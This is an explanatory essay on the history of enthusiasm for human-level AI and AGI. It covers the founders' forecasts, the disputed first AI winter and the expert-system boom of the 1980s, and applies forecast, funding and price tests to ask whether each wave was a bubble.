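# Human-level AI since 2003: the return of the goal, and whether each wave of enthusiasm was a bubble

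## What would make a wave of enthusiasm for human-level AI a bubble?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science in which researchers try to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them. It dates as a separate discipline from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Some of its founders expected machines to match the whole human intellect within a generation. Enthusiasm for that goal has since risen and fallen more than once, and critics have often called a rise a bubble. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by "human-level AI" and "bubble", and people use both terms loosely.

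### Human-level AI, AGI and narrow AI

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. This range distinguishes it from narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task. The usual example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess but could not play draughts or read a newspaper. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives AlphaFold as a more recent example of superhuman skill at a single task. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein more accurately than the most capable scientists can.

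From about 2002, a group of researchers revived the original goal under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many writers treat AGI and human-level AI as the same thing. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019), for instance, defines AGI as machine intelligence equal to a human's at any task. However, the first book to carry the name gives a definition, reprinted in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), that does not mention humans. It requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built. A machine could meet that definition and still fall well short of most people. It is therefore safer to use "AGI" only for what a particular speaker means by it.

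The definitions that do name a human standard differ in how high they set it. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers who survey experts often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence"; one common definition is a machine that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the human authors checked, compares this with a much stricter standard, a machine that matches the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard and scores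 machines from 0 to 100 percent on tests that psychologists devised for people.

The choice of standard can decide the answer. On a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, ChatGPT already ranked as "emerging AGI" because it did at least as well as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. GPT-4, a model behind ChatGPT that year, scores only 27 percent on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a similar dispute over a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. The two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether the term applied.

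*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools that "human-level" has no definite reference point, and that it is a sociological comparison with no place in a theoretical definition. This is a fair complaint about the phrase on its own, but a researcher can answer it by naming a comparison group. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The people and the machine would take the same tests of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and the researchers would report what share of the people the machine beats on each. Forecasting a machine above the median on all ten is different from forecasting one at the 99th percentile on all ten. The first would match at least half the sample on every faculty, while the second would match almost anyone in it.

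Another open question is how wide a range of tasks a system must handle to count as human-level. The 2023 DeepMind scale classes systems as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) records an objection by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who propose five levels of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. If they are right, human-level AI may not arrive on a single day, and some disputes about whether a predicted date was missed will have no clear answer.

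### Three meanings of "bubble"

The word "bubble" can refer to claims, funding or prices, and each needs its own test. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, call the term "conceptually unstable", and writing about AI supports this. The historian Thomas Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, uses it both for exaggerated claims (a "bubble of hype") and for a surge of government money. Economists usually apply it to prices. The Chicago Fed, a regional bank in the US central banking system, describes a bubble as a period in which securities trade at prices that fundamentals such as earnings do not justify. The commentator Faisal Hoque, in *There isn’t an AI bubble—there are three*, finds speculative, infrastructure and hype bubbles in AI at the same time, and advises most organisations to ignore two of them.

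Under the *forecast test*, a wave was a bubble if the dated claims people made during it turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's statement in May 2024 that its next model would bring new capabilities on the "path to AGI" cannot be tested this way because it gave no date. A claim must also specify which event it is about. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it spreads into ordinary products and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

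Under the *funding test*, a wave was a bubble if the money, people and attention devoted to human-level AI all grew quickly and then collapsed. The period of reduced funding and interest after such a collapse is called an AI winter. The phrase, modelled on "nuclear winter", was in circulation by 1984, when the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a possible AI winter to a conference panel. Start-ups would fail, large companies would lose interest, funders would turn away, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects.

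Under the *price test*, a wave was a bubble if investors paid more for companies or equipment than later earnings justified, and then lost heavily. A high price alone doesn't make a bubble, because later earnings may justify it. The underlying idea, which Wang and Chen take from the economist Joseph Stiglitz, is that an asset has a bubble component if its price is high today only because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow. The test is hard to apply where governments paid for the research, because a grant has no share price.

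An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose a company promises a machine that will do all the work of an accountant within ten years, and investors buy the company for $1 billion. The machine takes twenty-five years, but a half-finished version that reads invoices sells well and earns the investors $3 billion, so they do well even though the forecast was badly wrong. Now suppose instead that the machine arrives in year ten, as promised, but four rivals finish theirs in the same year. Competition drives the price of automated accounting down almost to the cost of running the computers, and investors who paid $10 billion for the company get back no more than $1 billion, even though the forecast was right. Research funding may depend on neither the forecast nor the investors' returns, since a new government could cancel its grants in year three while the work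 was on schedule.

Investors in successful technologies have been ruined before. Greenspan (2002), in *Economic volatility*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, recalled that demand for a number of high-tech products had been doubling or tripling every year in the late 1990s. Manufacturers added capacity even faster, and returns on high-tech firms' securities collapsed.

Whether a wave was a bubble is a separate question from what useful methods, products or people it left behind. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) writes of "productive bubbles", and counts grifters and wasteful overbuilders among their usual troubles. In the invented case, investors lost $9 billion but still left a working accounting machine, so a useful legacy is no evidence that a wave was not a bubble. Thousands of people working for a decade will nearly always leave something, so a wave deserves credit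 only for what later researchers and customers used and what would not have come about anyway.

### Why a wave in progress allows only a provisional verdict

The price test compares what investors pay now with earnings that do not exist yet. Greenspan said in 2002 that the Federal Reserve had been suspicious of share prices in the 1990s, but that only the bursting of a bubble confirmed that there had been one. Better statistics would not solve this problem because, as the economist Eugene Fama argued in work cited by Wang and Chen, any test of whether a price is too high also tests the analyst's own model of what the price should be. If the price differs from the model's estimate, the market may be wrong or the model may have left something out.

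Greenspan had an interest in this conclusion, since critics were blaming the Federal Reserve for not acting. Gongloff (2002) reported for CNN/Money that, according to material uncovered by a private research firm, Greenspan recognised the bubble while it was under way and even considered acting against it. That is evidence against the claim that nobody could have known. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that nobody could have proved it at the time, because many people hold equally firm suspicions that turn out to be wrong. The Chicago Fed noted that experts disagree even about past episodes, partly because the definition of a bubble is imprecise.

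In the meantime, an observer can watch for signs of strain. An analysis from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, suggests six indicators for the present AI boom: investment, the pace of data-centre construction, adoption, prices, competition between companies, and public trust. These can make a price bubble seem more or less likely, but they cannot prove one. The forecast and funding tests also have to wait, but only in part. In 2026, an observer can check forecasts for 2025 but not those for 2030, and funding that is still rising could later collapse.

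### The hype cycle, and who decides what counts as a wave

Many people picture the history of a technology as a hype cycle, a model that the consulting firm Gartner introduced in 1995. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, explain that it combines a bell-shaped curve of expectations with an S-shaped curve of technical maturity. Expectations rise quickly on early news and fall when the limitations become clear, while maturity climbs slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Together the curves give five stages: an innovation trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity.

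The model is a handy description but a weak guide to any particular wave, because it doesn't specify how long the stages last or how deep the trough is. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen concede that existing research gives firms and investors little help with timing. They add that AI is a changing collection of techniques, each of which rises and falls separately. Neural networks have been through several cycles. A single curve also combines claims, funding and prices, which the three tests treat separately.

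Historians disagree about how many waves and winters there have been. The standard account has a first winter from about 1974 to 1980. Haigh disputes it in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, in what should have been the worst years. These figures count people, not money, and Haigh allows that a few elite laboratories may well have suffered. But the membership figures show that one part of the funding test can point to collapse while another points to growth. Haigh accepts only one real winter, a two-decade slump that began in the late 1980s. The count also depends on which researchers one asks. According to *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, those who use "AI winter" for the funding decline of the late 1980s are often researchers in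 the older tradition of logic and explicit rules, and a separate term, "neural winter", refers to the lean times of neural networks.

Histories of AI can also omit a wave altogether. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen argue that this happened to the Semantic Web, a 2001 plan to add machine-readable meaning to web pages, and to the related software agents, programs that would schedule meetings or make purchases for a user. They converted sixteen charts and summaries of AI's history to a common scale from +10 (summer) to −10 (winter). The charts generally showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none mentioned either topic. Yet Google Scholar finds 463 items containing the phrase "software agents" from 1990 to 1994, and 15,700 from 2000 to 2004.

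That is good evidence of a surge in research, but some of the paper's larger numbers are less reliable. A search for software agents without a date limit gives 5.94 million results, while the counts for the exact phrase since 1970 add up to about 85,000, so the looser search evidently includes a lot of unrelated work. The 3.41 million results for the Semantic Web probably have the same fault, and the paper describes its counts as only indicative. Research on agents did not collapse afterwards, since the phrase still appears in 13,700 items from 2020 to 2024.

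The histories may have missed the Semantic Web because researchers at the time avoided the term "artificial intelligence", which had a bad name, much as McDermott had foreseen. This explanation comes from Ora Lassila, a co-author of the 2001 plan. The full vision never came about, but the work contributed to the knowledge graphs (databases of things and the relations between them) that Google and others now use in search.

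The Semantic Web's advocates wanted useful assistants more than human-level minds, which is a reason to leave it off a list of waves of enthusiasm for human-level AI. The same reasoning might exclude the boom of the 1980s, whose products were narrow. That boom stays on the list because its collapse did so much to make ambitious claims about AI disreputable. Another historian could fairly draw the lines elsewhere. The five waves are:

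- **1956 to 1973:** the founders' attempt to reproduce human thought in general, largely with US military money.
- **The 1980s:** the boom in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists.
- **2003 to 2011:** the return of human-level AI as a stated goal, under the name AGI, among a small group of researchers and in years that most histories treat as a winter.
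- **2012 to 2021:** the first decade of deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data.
- **Since 2022:** the boom in large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which is still under way.

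## Did the founders' promises of 1956 to 1973 end in a collapse?

Several of AI's founders predicted when machines would match the human intellect, and all of those dates passed without such a machine. The evidence for these failed forecasts is solid, but there is much weaker evidence for the general collapse that is usually said to have followed, in which disappointed governments cut off funding and the field entered its first winter. Haigh disputes that there was a general collapse.

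### What the founders promised

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed that ten people spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought one summer might bring "a significant advance" on language, abstraction, problem solving or self-improvement. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) consider this a reasonable plan for its time. The organisers knew computers as well as anyone. Machines were already doing mathematics that had required highly skilled people, and nobody yet had good reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be harder. But the proposal didn't acknowledge that some of its tasks might turn out to be much harder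 than others.

Forecasts with deadlines soon followed. In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and he and Newell published it as their joint work, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs.

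Long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) show what Simon was relying on. He, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had written a program that found proofs of theorems. Other programs played reasonable draughts, told the letter O from the letter A, designed small electric motors and composed music. Simon warned the audience that successful examples were still very few. His claim that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future" is too vague to check, but his chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late. In a reminiscence on Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, one listener who had read the papers on the RAND Corporation's chess program behind that prediction recalled laughing at the time from knowing "too much about chess".

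In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Later writers often date this line to 1965, which would move the deadline from 1980 to 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He doubts that it was about human-level AI, because Simon immediately went on to discuss comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is *relatively* better at it. Suppose a machine does clerical work ten times as fast as a person and gardening twice as fast. If machines are expensive, their owners will use them as clerks and hire people as gardeners, even though the machines are better at both. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in manual work on rough terrain, some kinds of open-ended problem solving, and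 services that depend on meeting face to face.

Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that Simon's 1960 predictions about how people and machines would divide their work held up remarkably well. In context, those predictions left people with work to do, contrary to a common impression. Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do still stands, because comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines are better at everything. Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM quotes another passage from 1960, in which Simon expected the technical means to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. That is a forecast of something very close to human-level AI by 1985 at the latest.

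Minsky was vaguer about dates. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". This had not happened when he died in 2016, but "may" makes the claim hard to refute. In 1967 he wrote more definitely that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain out of a machine's reach, and researchers would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s. Minsky later said in an interview, quoted in American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, that the field had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

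The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the most explicit dates, and revised them over the years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that someone would succeed within a century, which Good thought more likely than not. He thought a good enough machine could then design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow.

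Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why the last steps might be quick. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building a human baby's brain would mostly be a matter of expense, and a brain like the infant Newton's would cost only slightly more. His guess for all this was 1978, at a cost of $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He added that he might be wrong, and that machines might stop improving when they were extremely useful for finding information but uninspired at everything else.

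By 1965 Good was calling the goal an "ultraintelligent machine", which *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. In 1959 he had estimated that the machine was 20 years away. In 1970, according to Muehlhauser, his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years. He predicted the method better than the date. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a vast artificial neural network that learned from experience and was fluent in ordinary language, which fairly describes the source of much of the progress since 2012.

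These forecasts came from a few prominent people, and most early papers on AI gave no dates. Shannon had co-organised the Dartmouth workshop, but he wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied that these were nice bets and asked how long everyone would have to wait. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who soon became AI's most generous funder, reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps fifteen years for people and computers to work as partners, though Licklider added that it might be ten or 500. The researchers Donald Michie surveyed in 1972 were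 also divided.

### The quotation in Life magazine

The best-known forecast of the period may never have been made. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in Life magazine, quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist "in from three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would be a genius within months of starting to educate itself. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this a little optimistic and commonly said they needed fifteen years.

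Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The histories that Muehlhauser collected also give reasons to distrust the reporter, Darrach. His article opens with a detailed eyewitness account of the robot, Shakey, rolling down a corridor, finding a ramp and pushing a block off a platform. But Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computers throughout his visit. Raphael also called many of the quotations imaginary or completely out of context. The article misspells Shakey's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". It also claims that Shakey, with suitable equipment, could explore the moon for months, although according to the historian Daniel Crevier, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

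Minsky's denial and Raphael's testimony make the Life quotation poor evidence of what AI researchers expected, though they don't settle what Minsky believed in 1970. He later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that line dates from 1981. Setting the Life quotation aside changes little, since Minsky's 1967 forecast appeared under his own name.

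### Why the early methods did not scale

Many early programs worked by search. They listed the steps they could take, then the steps that could follow each of those, and so on until they found a path to their goal. The number of possible paths multiplies with each step, a problem called the *combinatorial explosion*. In chess, a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking ahead one move by each side means examining 30 × 30 = 900 positions. Looking two moves ahead means 810,000, and three means 729 million. A game of 40 moves a side has around 10<sup>118</sup> possible lines of play. A computer 810,000 times faster than its predecessor could search only two moves further ahead in the same time.

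Simon and Newell understood the problem and addressed it with the *heuristic*, a rule of thumb for deciding which branches to ignore. Good heuristics let a program find a good enough solution, without guaranteeing the best one. But a rule that prunes a chess tree well doesn't help a program plan a journey. In the 1970s, as Haigh recounts, researchers applied the new mathematics of computational complexity to planning, learning and reasoning. They found that nearly all the key problems were NP-complete or worse, meaning that nobody knew a method that would stay fast on every case as the problem grew. Progress would be slow and come from methods that worked only in some cases.

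The programs also lacked background knowledge. A child who hears that Mary had a little lamb knows that she did not eat it. Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, told Darrach that explaining this to a computer took a page of instructions, if Darrach quoted him more reliably than he quoted Minsky. Minsky later suggested in an interview with Discover that people draw on perhaps 50 million small anecdotes and have some unknown way of finding the few that are relevant. Shannon had seen the same obstacle in machine translation by 1963. Programs could produce rough translations from grammar alone, but they would need at least a primitive notion of what the text meant to produce first-rate ones.

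Both problems are easy to miss in a demonstration. A small artificial world has few branches to search and few facts to know, so a program can look intelligent there and fail almost everywhere else. When Danny Hillis, who later designed parallel computers, arrived at MIT in 1974, AI was growing explosively. Hillis recalled that a few years later "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". Newell spent much of the rest of his career on this problem. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) describes his increasing focus on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that stopped the early programs from growing into a general theory of mind.

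### What Dreyfus argued, and how it has aged

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted much of this trouble in 1965, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for RAND. He saw the same sequence across the field: early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulties, then disappointment. He thought this happened because people and computers work in very different ways. People recognise objects through processes they aren't conscious of, and they use context to settle what an ambiguous sentence means. A program following explicit rules could do neither, so Dreyfus expected the optimism of 1965 to fade and good chess computers to remain a long way off.

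Armstrong and colleagues call these predictions astoundingly prescient and judge that Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons. They don't blame the researchers who ignored him, since he had no background in computing and outsiders who contradict experts are usually wrong. His tone didn't help either. Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with the AI researchers, came to much the same view after reading the report itself. A weaker critic of the time, the librarian Mortimer Taube, argued in 1961 that Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems rules out machine intelligence, but he didn't explain why it would not also rule out human intelligence.

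Dreyfus also went beyond the evidence. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that researchers would eventually have to consider non-digital machines. By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, digital computers could beat anyone at chess and had won *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show whose clues are full of ambiguity. The large language models of the 2020s, which also run on digital computers, can do much more.

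How badly this counts against Dreyfus depends on what he meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser thinks the context shows that he meant a computer programmed with the explicit symbolic rules of the 1960s. On that reading, Dreyfus's claim has held up very well, because the later advances in language came from networks that learn from examples. Armstrong and colleagues take the words more literally and give no weight to Dreyfus's later statement that he had never called AI's goals impossible. On either reading, his work explains well why the methods of 1965 would stall, but it is a poor guide to what other methods could do on the same kind of machine.

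### Was there a first AI winter?

The usual story of the AI winter rests on decisions by funders in two countries. In 1966 ALPAC, a scientific committee sponsored by the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one doing so. US government money for translation projects dried up. Funding for neural networks also shrank to almost nothing after 1969, when Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple networks could not do certain things.

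Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a report on AI from the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill, and it appeared in 1973. Lighthill supported work on industrial automation and work that helped to explain the brain, but he opposed funding attempts to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. According to Haigh, the council had wanted a justification for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Michie's at Edinburgh, so the report was hardly a neutral finding that the field had failed.

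The largest funder was ARPA, the US military's research agency, which reportedly spent more on AI during the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, which did not have to compete formally for it or commit to specific results. In 1973 Congress prohibited the agency from funding work that was not directly related to military needs, because it was concerned, in the Vietnam years, that the military had too much power over university research. AI laboratories therefore lost an undemanding funder partly for reasons unrelated to whether their programs worked.

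Haigh accepts that these events happened but doubts that they amounted to a winter. His main evidence is that membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978. The group grew by about 23 percent a year during this supposed winter, up from about 19 percent a year between 1969 and 1973. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978, by which time one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh also searched Google's database of printed books and found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s, after stalling for a few years in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age.

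Haigh argues that many people nevertheless remember a winter because any slowdown at ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, hurt most at a few elite laboratories, whose researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many universities that had never received a large ARPA contract. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, although researchers from MIT, Stanford, SRI and Carnegie Mellon still dominated it.

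This is good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, but membership could have tripled while research money fell, especially if the newcomers worked in other fields. Joining an interest group takes little commitment, and a curious programmer counted the same as the head of a laboratory. SIGART belonged to an American society, so its growth is weak evidence about Britain, where the cuts are hardest to dispute. The book counts include critics of AI as well as supporters. Most importantly for the history of human-level AI, neither measure shows what the new enthusiasts were trying to build. Haigh calls these counts only a first step in the analysis.

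Evidence about funding would be more direct, and some of it supports Haigh. Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey and later wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 AI's "boomtimes". He acknowledges that the Lighthill report and the new ARPA rules caused difficulties for basic research, but says the promise of useful applications sustained overall funding from government and industry. Nilsson belonged to one of the elite laboratories, so not every insider who wrote the field's history remembered a winter.

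### Applying the three tests

By the forecast test, this wave was a bubble. Simon's chess champion arrived thirty years late, and 1978, 1980 and 1985 all passed without a machine that could do every kind of work a person can. General optimism about computers does not fully explain the failure. Haigh notes that forecasts from the same era about graphics, databases and communication by computer were also too optimistic, but that reality eventually met and surpassed them. However, the failure belongs to Simon, Minsky, Good and those who agreed with them, not to Shannon or Pierce.

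AI as a discipline probably had no winter in the 1970s, although the founders' original goal lost support. Funding collapsed for machine translation in the United States, for neural networks, and for AI at most British universities, but the membership figures and Nilsson's account both point to growth in the field as a whole. Lighthill had singled out the general science of machine intelligence for rejection, and Nilsson recalls that during the 1970s researchers turned from general problem solvers to programs with expertise in one subject. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts still discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the medium term.

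The price test barely applies. Governments paid for most of the work, and researchers had produced almost nothing with clear commercial potential, so there was no substantial AI industry whose shares investors could overprice. The public sums were also small by Cold War standards. The same military budgets were paying for a continental air-defence network and nuclear missile guidance systems.

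## Was the boom of the 1980s about human-level AI?

In the 1980s AI became a substantial industry for the first time. It mostly sold narrow products such as expert systems, each of which did part of one specialist's job. Hardly anyone published a prediction of when human-level AI would arrive. Some of the researchers and officials behind the boom hoped for much more, but the collapse at the end of the decade discredited both the products and those hopes.

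### How an expert system worked

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had studied under Simon, responded to the early programs' lack of background knowledge by giving each new program a specialist's knowledge of one subject. As Haigh describes in Communications of the ACM, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a human expert and turned the answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A separate program, the *inference engine*, applied the rules to each case. When the program got a test case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind the mistake and asked the expert what to change. Feigenbaum's group built Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and then extracted its inference engine so that others could load it with rules about other subjects.

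The best-known commercial example was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check orders for its VAX computers. DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that didn't work together. Technical editors had to find these faults and write assembly instructions. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at DEC, reports that this work caused a bottleneck and that many attempts to automate it had failed.

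John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not Drew McDermott of Yale) took on the problem in December 1978. In *The Formative Years*, he recalls spending a few days learning the basics at DEC, reading two manuals and writing a prototype of about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. He then showed its output to DEC's experts, and each mistake they found led to several new rules. By September 1979 there were about 750 rules, so the special cases had taken about twice as many as the basic task.

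One rule applied when XCON was assigning devices and found an unassigned disk drive that could connect to two controllers. If two suitable controllers were free, XCON attached the drive to both. The inference engine compared every rule with the current state of the order, carried out one whose conditions held, and started again. A typical order had 90 components and took about 1,000 of these steps. With an average of three possible paths at each step, there were roughly 10<sup>477</sup> possible sequences, far more than in a game of chess. XCON did very little searching because its rules described each situation so precisely that a matching rule was nearly always right. This detailed knowledge let XCON avoid the combinatorial explosion, but only in situations that the rules covered.

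Haigh gives 480 rules for the first release of XCON. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, which uses the program's university name, counts 772, with 480 about configuration and the rest holding more general knowledge. In a trial on 50 real orders, six experts found only 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. In regular use from May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders, although some of the reports turned out to be misunderstandings. DEC had expected XCON to get at least 90 percent of orders right. McDermott concluded that the trial had covered only a tiny fraction of the orders customers could place.

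XCON did improve. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent, and puts the saving at $25 million a year. DEC claimed more than $40 million for XCON and a related system. Other companies wanted the same result because good specialists were scarce and expensive. According to a textbook quoted by Muehlhauser, nearly every major US corporation had an AI group, and the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. That total includes robots, vision systems and specialised hardware as well as expert systems.

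### Governments join in

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. One aim was to let people use computers in ordinary language. Feigenbaum presented the project to Americans as a grave economic threat and called for a national programme in response. *What is DARPA’s Strategic Computing Program?* (2019) quotes him telling a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 1983 that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable". He was not a neutral witness, having co-founded three companies in the field.

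DARPA, the US military research agency, set out its own plan that October. *Strategic Computing* (1983) uses an example from a recent conflict to explain why the armed forces wanted more adaptable machines. Aircraft approached a radar in groups of four and then flew off in four directions. The radar's computer kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Engineers needed several days to program a solution at home and fly it out to the radar sites. DARPA wanted computers that could cope with such surprises by themselves, and estimated that the program's first five years would cost about $600 million.

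The plan had three initial applications, which were a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management* says that the planners picked applications that would intrigue the services and fit the likely technology. Haigh says the programme relied on the risky assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would work on a large scale once computers were faster.

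In Britain, the Alvey programme restored the AI funding that the government had cut after the Lighthill report. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), to compete with Japan. MCC supported Cyc, the most ambitious AI project of the decade. Its leader, Doug Lenat, wanted to give a machine the everyday knowledge that programs of the 1960s had lacked. He estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading.

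Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. A team of 400 would have completed 2,000 person-years of work in five years, so these figures are probably for the whole consortium. Cyc never reached the point where it could take over its own education. A private company took on the project in 1994, and Cyc eventually grew to 30 million rules.

### Narrow products and larger hopes

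Muehlhauser concludes that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about useful narrow products. In a collection of published forecasts, he found only three made by individuals between 1971 and 1992 about human-level AI or something like it. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were calculations of when computers might match the estimated processing power of the human brain, and had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser warns that the compilers may have missed forecasts made outside their own social circles. Even so, the contrast with the 1960s is striking, because the 1980s had far more money and publicity to encourage bold predictions.

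The press coverage he quotes also supports him. A 1982 article in Fortune opened with the question of whether AI was close to a breakthrough as important as the Industrial Revolution, but it mostly described how hard it was to get simple programs to work. It warned of a "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards an intelligent machine. Two years later the same writer reported that Minsky and the Yale researcher Roger Schank thought expert systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

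Other evidence suggests larger ambitions. DARPA promised computers with "human-like" abilities to plan and reason, and Cyc was an attempt to give a computer general knowledge. Some customers thought general intelligence already existed. At the 1984 conference, Schank described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer believed that an expert system contained everything a person knew and behaved just like that person. When Schank objected that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

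Muehlhauser is right about the market, and the exceptions are mostly in research. DARPA's language was grand, but its plan described machines that would assist people or carry out particular military tasks. In their history of the programme, *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) found that even its veterans disagreed about what it had been trying to achieve. Cyc is the clearest exception, because it could not have succeeded without something close to general understanding. But Lenat had estimated how much work it would take, not when human-level AI would arrive. Schank, who cared about the original goal, complained that the conference had become a show for investors and that too few people still wanted to do the science.

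### The AI winter, imagined and real

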